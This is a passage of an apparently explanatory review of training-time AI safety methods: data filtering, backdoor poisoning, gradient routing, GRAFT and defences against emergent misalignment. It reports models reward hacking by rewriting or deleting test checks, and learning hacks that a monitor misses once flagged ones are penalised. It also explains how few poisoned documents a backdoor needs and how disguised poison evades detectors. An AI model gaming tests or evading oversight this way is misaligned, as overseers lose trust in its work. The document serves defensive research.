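The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown in learning. A slowdown of 100 means the filtered model predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computing power. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000, while removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

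It was also easier to teach the token-filtered models to refuse. After training on medical questions paired with refusals, models trained with tokens hidden refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with documents removed often refused ordinary requests too.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, because the filter then removes nearly all of the medical text and a large model can still learn other subjects from what is left. However, lowering the threshold also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

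Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Their experiments were too small to rule this out. Selective gradient masking might help with missed documents. It confines what the model learns from flagged text to particular weights, and according to *DETER* (2026), it can outperform filtering when the labels are imperfect.

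### Why a few missed documents can be enough for a backdoor

Removing 98% of the relevant text leaves a model with much less to learn from, but backdoors need far less text than ordinary knowledge does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were not. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

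The success of this attack depends on how many poisoned documents get through the filter, regardless of their share of the data. If a filter caught 98% of them, an attacker would need to plant about 12,500 to get 250 through. That would make the attack much harder, but a developer can't measure a filter's recall on poison that nobody has identified. A virology filter would let through the poisoned notes on code changes from the command-line study, because they have nothing to do with viruses. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training text.

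They did not test whether such a backdoor survives realistic safety training, so their experiment doesn't show that it would reach users. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

### From knowledge to tendencies

A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique, but it can lie or insult people without any specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. They point to earlier studies in which developers filtered out toxic text and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak. One explanation is that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

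In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from what they read about AI. They trained models of the same size and design as those in *Deep Ignorance*. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for the final phase. For two other models, they kept all the original text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

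The researchers then described 4,174 situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. In one, the model had to decide whether to make its successor secretly loyal to its own goals. The artificial documents covered 2,671 situations, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

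| Training data | Situations with matching documents (%) | Situations without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The second column is the better test of unforeseen failures, because the first partly measures whether the model can recall documents about nearly identical situations. Filtering and adding good examples both still helped in the second column, though adding good examples helped much more, and the bad examples made no difference. Tice and colleagues note that their good examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contains almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice.

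Part of the benefit remained after ordinary safety training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the bad action in 34% of the situations with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The good examples also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training, so a developer could try this on an existing model. Scores on general tests fell by two to four percentage points. Developers can also mix chosen safety data into later fine-tuning.

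However, choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

### Looking for unusual training examples

All of these filters require the developer to choose a subject to look for. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data can instead look for examples that differ from the rest. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) did this for image classifiers by training a classifier on the suspect data and recording its activations for every image with a given label. Poisoned images may look normal, but the classifier uses the trigger to classify them, so their activations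 tend to differ from those of clean images.

Write h_i for the activations on image i and h̄ for their average over all images with the same label. The method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition, and gives each image a score:

score_i = (v · (h_i − h̄))²

The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the classifier on the rest. Nobody has to know the trigger.

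This works only if the poisoned images stand out enough to determine v. Suppose they make up a fraction ε of the images and their average lies a distance d from that of the clean ones. They add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction, and this amount has to exceed σ², the largest variance of the clean images in any direction. If ε is 10%, d has to be more than about 3.3σ. If ε is 0.00016%, the share of poisoned tokens in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models, d has to be about 800σ. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge collection of text.

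An attacker can also make poisoned images resemble clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned in this way. The researchers specified which label was affected and let the method flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half in the best case.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

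Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. A developer could use it to find the documents behind a bad behaviour, remove them and retrain. Let f be a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of a malicious command. The most direct way to find the effect of a document z is to train the model again without z and see how f changes. This is far too expensive for millions of documents, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect a quantity. One method, TracIn, uses versions of the model saved during training:

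influence of z on f ≈ −Σ_t η_t ∇f(θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here θ_t are the weights at time t, η_t is the size of the training step, and L(z, θ_t) is the loss on document z. The influence is large if the changes that help the model predict z also strengthen the behaviour.

Attribution can be unreliable even when the behaviour is well known. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) discusses a study that traced toxic language in a small model to its training data. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents scored highly because of common words or a single odd token. When the researchers corrected for this and targeted short passages, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its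 original level.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a planted behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a model received extra reward for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded responses from training had weakened the behaviour, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect. The behaviour therefore had a cause in the training data that a good attribution method should be able to find.

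Attribution methods picked out the rewarded responses more than four times as often as chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well. Both mostly identified the training steps at which the model learned a lot, and did not show which responses taught it the behaviour. When Nautiyal examined individual responses, the results varied between training runs.

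Attribution is even harder to use on a behaviour that nobody has seen, because the calculation needs f, and a developer who knows neither the behaviour nor its trigger has no f. A developer who knows the behaviour but not the trigger could write an example of it and measure its probability, but one of Nautiyal's results suggests that this may not work. Gradients from "QZXBT" in the model's own responses pointed in a consistent direction in all three training runs. Gradients from an artificial example, with the word placed at the start of a reply, were unrelated to that direction or pointed slightly the opposite way.

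Attribution might still help with later models. Matlin and colleagues propose using it to learn what kinds of text cause a known problem, then filtering that text out of future training data. They report no experiments of their own. The approach works only if the cause is concentrated in a small part of the data. Nautiyal cites a study in which sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, was spread so widely that filtering it out would have removed much of the dataset.

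### What developers report

Rathi and Radford wrote in January 2026 that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, citing earlier documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI has since confirmed the practice for newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and its 2026 preview system card for GPT-5.6 mentions rigorous filtering to "mitigate potential risks". Neither phrase indicates which subjects the company filtered out or how much text it removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had criticized developers' statements for the same lack of detail. Without such details, outsiders can't estimate a filter's precision or recall.

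Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering is the usual safeguard in this field. Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for their protein model.

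## Confining unwanted learning to weights that can be deleted

Gradient routing is a training method that can limit the damage from harmful documents that a filter misses. The developer keeps the known harmful examples in the training data but lets them change only a small, reserved group of weights, then deletes those weights after training. If the model also stores what it learns from unlabelled harmful text in the reserved weights, deleting them removes that knowledge as well.

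### How the routing works

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. To remove a capability, they added neurons (processing units) to a network, used masks to direct what the network learned from harmful text towards those neurons, and deleted them. Brief fine-tuning on harmless text then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

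*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. The method reserves a few units in every layer, and the weights of these units are called forget weights, while all other weights are called retain weights. In the paper's largest model, the reserved units in each layer were 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. A document's label determines how the model trains on it.

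| Label | Forget weights during prediction | Weights that the document can change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | On | Forget weights only |
| Harmless | Set to zero | Retain weights only |
| None | On | Both |

Switching off the forget weights for harmless documents trains the rest of the network to work without those weights. Documents the classifier is unsure about go into the unlabelled group, which can make up most of the data. After training, the developer sets all the forget weights to zero.

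### One update by hand

Suppose a model has one retain weight r and one forget weight f, and predicts ŷ = (r + f)x. With the loss ½(ŷ − y)², the gradient is (ŷ − y)x for both weights. Both weights start at zero, and each update subtracts half the gradient. The harmful fact is that x = 1 should give y = 1. The model trains on two labelled examples of this fact and then on one that the classifier missed.

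| Example | Prediction | Gradient | r after the update | f after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled harmful | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Harmful but unlabelled | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

On the first example, ordinary training would raise both weights to 0.5, but SGTM blocks the update to r. After the third example, the developer sets f to zero, and the model then predicts 0.125, whereas the harmful answer is 1.

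A filter would have removed the two labelled examples and missed the third. A model with only the weight r would then have made an error of 1 on that example and raised r to 0.5, four times its value under routing. Routing left less of the fact in r because f had already learned most of it, so the missed example produced only a small error and a small update.

### Absorption

Once labelled examples have trained the forget weights on a subject, the model also uses those weights to predict related text that nobody labelled. It makes smaller errors on that text, so the retain weights learn less from it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

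In a real network, the forget weights may also receive a larger share of each update. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, so the outgoing weights of neurons that respond strongly to virology change more when the model trains on virology text. The two-weight model does not show this effect because r and f always receive equal updates from unlabelled examples.

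If absorption is reliable, a developer could remove most of a problem by recognising only some examples of it. Cloud and colleagues found signs of this in a language model with 303 million parameters. They routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that make up the model's activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

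They then tried to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model by routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deleting the forget weights, they repaired the model on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents. Its loss on virology text was 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with an increase of 0.032 on ordinary text. When they excluded the 20 routed tokens, the increase on virology text was still 0.171, so the deletion had removed more than the ability to predict those words.

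### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more precisely by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove its Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide the labels on any share of the Spanish ones. Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through, while SGTM became less effective only gradually as the unlabelled share rose. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter, but the resulting model's English was only about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data for 80% as long.

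To measure how much Spanish reached the retain weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model:

leakage = Spanish tokens that teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from any documents the filter missed.

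Leakage fell as the researchers increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size, it stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. That is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny by current standards. The leakage figures may also be too low, because deleting weights can make a model give absurdly low probabilities to Spanish words, which understates how much Spanish it retains. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments but not in this one.

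They also tested SGTM with natural labelling errors. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, relying on Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. These labels miss some biology, because an article labelled as medicine can contain plenty of it. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

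The table shows the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that a model trained on all the data would have reached the same loss with 95% less compute.

| Test subject | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) | SGTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General knowledge | −10 | −15 | 5 |

SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It had a 5% penalty on general knowledge, though the researchers give 6% elsewhere. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the computing saved on biology to train on more general text. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed military topics. The original form of gradient routing was much less efficient, finishing training with about the same losses that the weak filter had reached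 a fifth of the way through.

In a relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject, needed only 13 million.

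SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may come from the SGTM model's weaker general knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues started from a weakly filtered model with equally weak general knowledge, it needed about as much retraining as the SGTM model. The SGTM model also improved faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of its biology knowledge only superficially.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each language would update each group of weights in the bilingual model. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the forget weights than English text did. But updates to the retain weights were similar in size for both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the very low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

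### Several subjects and larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own small module. The subjects tested were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could delete all four modules from the public version of a model and keep the virology module in a version for approved medical researchers.

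With complete labels, GRAM and filtering removed about the same amount of unwanted knowledge at every model size, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They also trained 800-million-parameter models with only half of the data labelled. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model then did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, and the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. GRAM removed more than filtering did, but it still left much of the unwanted knowledge.

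Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption explains the difference, but they did not test this directly. They also don't know whether later fine-tuning would weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic, which contributed to the research, has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. The company warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

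In the tests with missing labels, the labelled and unlabelled harmful examples were of the same kind. For instance, the labelled Spanish stories were no different from the unlabelled ones. Real detectors, however, make systematic errors and can miss an entire form of misbehaviour every time.

### When a penalty teaches a model to avoid detection

Systematic errors are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where they can lead to undetected reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend, such as rewriting a test so that any program passes it. A developer can penalise the hacks that a monitor flags, but any kinds of hack the monitor does not detect still receive full reward.

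Cloud and colleagues saw a simple version of this with an agent that was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost in a five-by-five grid. The reward depended on which one the agent reached, but only in supervised episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were supervised. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost under supervision and otherwise to head for the ghost if it was nearby.

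Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found the same problem in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number. For example, it might have to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. It received both the program to complete and the test that would check it, and returned edited versions of both. It could cheat in three ways:

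- replace the test with one that always passes
- delete the part of the test that checks whether it used each number once
- swap the problem for an easier one

The monitor flagged attempts that replaced the test but not attempts that deleted the check. Without a penalty, the model learned to replace the test in most of its attempts. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the rewards and the monitor's flags would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

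### How GRAFT uses an imperfect monitor

Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide which weights to update and leaves the rewards alone. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. With both adapters on, let the model attempt each task several times. Give every attempt its usual reward, even if the monitor flags it.
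3. Subtract the average reward of the unflagged attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward, and divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.
4. Use unflagged attempts to update both adapters. Use flagged attempts to update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
5. Alongside this, train the retain adapter by itself in an anchor environment, a set of similar tasks in which cheating is impossible.
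6. At the end, delete the forget adapter.

If U, H and A are the gradients from unflagged attempts, flagged attempts and the anchor environment, each computed for the adapter in question, the updates follow

retain adapter: U + 0 × H + A

forget adapter: U + 2 × H

The factor of 2 makes up for the update that the retain adapter does not receive, so training does not favor hacks that the monitor misses. Without the factor, training would reinforce flagged hacks more weakly than unflagged ones, which would act like a mild penalty.

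The researchers also tried LoRA, a common kind of adapter that adds its changes to the model's existing weights, but it separated the behaviours less well. They suspect that two LoRA adapters tend to receive similar updates from unflagged attempts, much like r and f in the two-weight model.

### What GRAFT removed

On the number puzzles, the model with both adapters replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, below the 4.7% measured before reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had at the start. When the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model hacked in about 22% of attempts, so much of the improvement came from the routing.

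Two other methods, inoculation prompting and preventive steering, reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Both encourage the bad behaviour during training and stop encouraging it afterwards. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

Ward and colleagues also built six small environments for SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and could earn extra reward by adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor missed "indeed", and penalising flagged attempts taught the model to use that word consistently. Across the six environments, removing flagged attempts from training had much the same effect as penalising them, and the model switched almost entirely to hacks that the monitor missed. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested.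 Its final models were better at the intended tasks than the original model, but often worse than models trained with a penalty.

In the largest test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, without reinforcement learning, on records of other AI systems doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and they labelled only a fifth of the hacks. To see how easily they could bring the behaviour out, they then told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time. The GRAFT model also solved about as many tasks honestly as the one trained on perfectly filtered data.

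With zero hacks in 99 attempts, the 95% upper bound on this one model's hacking rate is about 3% for similar tasks. Without instructions to cheat, most methods had hacking rates below about 5%, so the test could not clearly separate them. Ward and colleagues also point out that developers may not want a model that ignores a user's instruction to cheat.

### Whether partial detection helps with unknown flaws

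These results are promising for preventing unforeseen failures, because catching some forms of reward hacking was often enough to avoid others. But the evidence for this is stronger in some of the three sets of experiments than in others.

With the number puzzles, the unflagged kinds of hack never became common. The model had already found a hack that earned full reward, so training put little pressure on it to find another. GRAFT therefore prevented those hacks from developing, and the experiment does not show whether it could have removed them once they had developed. The programming test doesn't show this either, because the researchers labelled a random selection of hacks rather than leaving out a particular kind.

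The small environments provide better evidence. In some of them, the model kept using unflagged hacks throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still removed most of the behaviour. However, the flagged and unflagged hacks were very similar. Adding "indeed" is almost the same as adding "actually" and earns the same reward on the same questions, so a model could easily learn both with the same neurons. That is much less likely for two unrelated flaws, such as reward hacking and a secret political loyalty.

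Even with closely related hacks, the result depended on which ones the monitor caught. In an arithmetic environment with the same four words, the monitor originally caught "indeed" and missed the other three. When the researchers reversed this, the GRAFT model hacked at a rate of about 60%. About four-fifths of the hacks at the start of training had contained "indeed", so the reversed monitor probably missed most of them. Reversing the monitor in two other environments made little difference, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the large share of hacks it still caught. A developer can't calculate that share for an unknown flaw.

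Tests of the puzzle-trained model on other programming tasks provide some further evidence. With both adapters on, it often copied the expected answers from the tests into its programs, a hack that the puzzles had not allowed, so the forget adapter had learned something broader than replacing a test. On one set of tasks, the model's hacking rate was 39.6%, compared with 11.5% for the original model, and deleting the forget adapter reduced it to 9.9%. But when the researchers changed the format of the tasks in five ways, the extra hacking disappeared in four of them.

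It is also unclear how much absorption contributes. GRAFT did better on the programming tasks than a method that first trains the forget adapter on labelled hacks and then freezes it, which suggests that letting the adapter keep learning from unlabelled hacks helps. But in informal tests in the small environments, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had seen in the forget weights.

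GRAFT has practical limits too. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every prompt, so the retain adapter had no honest attempts to learn from. GRAFT may also need a suitable anchor environment. Leaving out the anchor made no significant difference on the number puzzles, but it reduced performance on the intended task to almost zero in two of the small environments and below the original model's level in a third. An anchor environment should offer no opportunities to cheat, and a developer can't easily confirm this for kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of. For the small environments, the researchers used the original tasks as the anchor and penalised flagged hacks there. For the programming test, the anchor was a random 1% of the unlabelled records, including some with hacks. Ward and colleagues consider this acceptable when the training data is fixed, but warn that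 in reinforcement learning, any hack rewarded in the anchor environment could become more common and remain in the final model.

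## Limiting how far fine-tuning changes a model

GRAFT needs a monitor that catches at least some of the misbehaviour. A developer who has no examples of it can start from a model they trust and limit how far fine-tuning changes it. If the original model behaves well on nearly all prompts, a model that stays close to it should too. The developer doesn't have to know what might go wrong, but the limit can also stop the model from learning what they want to teach it.

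### Emergent misalignment

The usual test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by accident and described in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. No example mentioned the flaw or any harmful intent. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. A developer who tested only the models' code would have missed this change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the rate of harmful answers as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

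Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also causes emergent misalignment, and even harmless data can. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning on answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A developer could use this distance to decide which prompts to test first.

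### Penalties on change

One way to keep a model close to its starting point is to add a penalty to the loss. Write θ_0 for the trusted starting weights, θ for the current weights and λ for the strength of the penalty. The penalty can apply to the weights, the outputs or the activations:

weights: L_task + λ‖θ − θ_0‖²

outputs: L_task + λ D_KL(p ‖ q)

activations: L_task + λ‖h_θ − h_θ0‖²

Here p and q are the probabilities that the current and original models give to each possible next token, and h stands for the activations.

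*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) recommended the weight penalty for image classifiers. The standard penalty at the time pulled all weights towards zero, which could itself move a model away from what it had learned.

Distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, because different weights can produce the same outputs. If a model predicts (r + f)x, for example, the weights r = 1, f = 0 and r = 0, f = 1 give identical predictions. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues therefore proposed the activation penalty, which they call LDIFS, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They fine-tuned an image model on satellite photographs and measured how well its activations could still be used to classify eight other kinds of image. Average accuracy fell by 3.75 percentage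 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.85 with the weight penalty, but rose by 1.32 with LDIFS. All three models classified about 98–99% of the satellite photographs correctly.

The output penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose the original model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and fine-tuning changes this to 50% each. The divergence is

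0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This cost is the same whether the unlikely token began an insult or the correct answer to a question the original model got wrong. Small changes are almost free. Moving from 99/1 to 98/2 costs only about 0.004 nats, even though it doubles the chance of the unlikely token.

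*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested a KL penalty calculated only on the fine-tuning examples. Such a penalty doesn't directly measure how the model changes on other prompts, such as those containing a backdoor trigger.

A simpler way to limit change is to stop training early. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this completely avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the task. It worked less well when the training data was bad medical advice, because misalignment appeared early, as the model was learning the task. The developer also has to test saved versions of the model for broad misbehaviour to know when to stop.

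### Supplying the bad trait during training

Preventive steering takes the opposite approach and pushes the model towards a bad trait while it trains. The developer first has the model answer the same questions under an "evil" instruction and a helpful one. The average difference in activations gives a direction e, which the developer adds at one layer throughout fine-tuning:

h̃ = h + αe

Here α sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding e.

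Suppose the bad examples would move the activations 4 units in the evil direction. If the developer supplies 5 units during training, the weights have to contribute −1 to fit the examples. When the developer then removes the 5 units, the model is 1 unit further from evil than it was at the start. Real training is less exact, but the same reasoning suggests that steering away from the trait during training should backfire, and Drake and Eberstadt found that it can. When they did this while training a model on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate.

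Inoculation prompting limits how far fine-tuning changes a model by adding an instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to training examples that contain bad answers. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less. In one test, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capitals, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

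The instruction has to describe the bad behaviour, which a developer may not know beforehand. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) list this as a limitation in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They found that instructions usually protected better if they brought out more of the behaviour in the original model, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five tests. Small changes in wording could also make a large difference, and in one test "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

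But a general description can be enough. Tan and colleagues used the same "malicious, evil" instruction against insecure code, reward hacking and the unusual tastes, and it greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three. They also trained a model on data in which a trigger accompanied all the insecure code. An instruction to be evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely prevented the backdoor from working, even though it didn't name the trigger. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer would at least have to suspect a backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can still misbehave under some ordinary instructions.

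### Mixing in safety data

A developer can also add examples of good behaviour to the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues took such examples from a public collection of harmless requests and helpful answers, and compared random examples with selected ones.

To select them, they used several models that they had deliberately misaligned. For each answer, they calculated the average loss per token under the aligned model, A, and the mean of the same figure for the misaligned models, M. The exponential of the average loss is called perplexity, and it measures how surprising a model finds a text. The score is

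s = (M − A) / (A + ε),

where ε is a small number that keeps very low values of A from dominating the ranking. If A is 1.0 and M is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. If A is 2.0 and M is 2.2, it is only about 0.1. High-scoring answers are those that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one finds surprising, so a model that turns evil during fine-tuning will predict them badly and incur a high loss.

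Many of the top answers were refusals, and adding these made the models' replies less coherent. The researchers therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" near the start.

The models used for selection had not been trained on the data that the defence was protecting against. In the test on insecure code, for example, they had been trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. The method therefore has to work on a new subject, but not on a new kind of flaw, because all the models had emergent misalignment.

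### Comparing the defences

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four harmful datasets: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples, and the defences that mixed in data added 5% more. The models then answered 24 general questions, and another model judged whether each answer was misaligned and whether it was coherent.

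The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The first four columns are for the smaller model, and the last is the larger model's average over the four datasets.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 30.3 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | Not reported |
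| Preventive steering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| Random safety data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Selected safety data, with refusals | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| Selected safety data, without refusals | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Safety prompts with the original model's own answers | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Preventive steering did best overall. The KL penalty came close, reducing misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset for the smaller model. The KL penalty's result is more encouraging for unforeseen failures, because the penalty contains no description of evil. LDIFS did almost nothing, although it had preserved knowledge well in image models. Its results hardly changed across the strengths the researchers tried, so they don't show whether a much stronger penalty would work.

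Selecting the safety data helped the smaller model. For the larger model, selected data had little advantage over random examples with 5% extra data, but a substantial advantage with 50%. Inoculation prompting was much more effective in the larger model.

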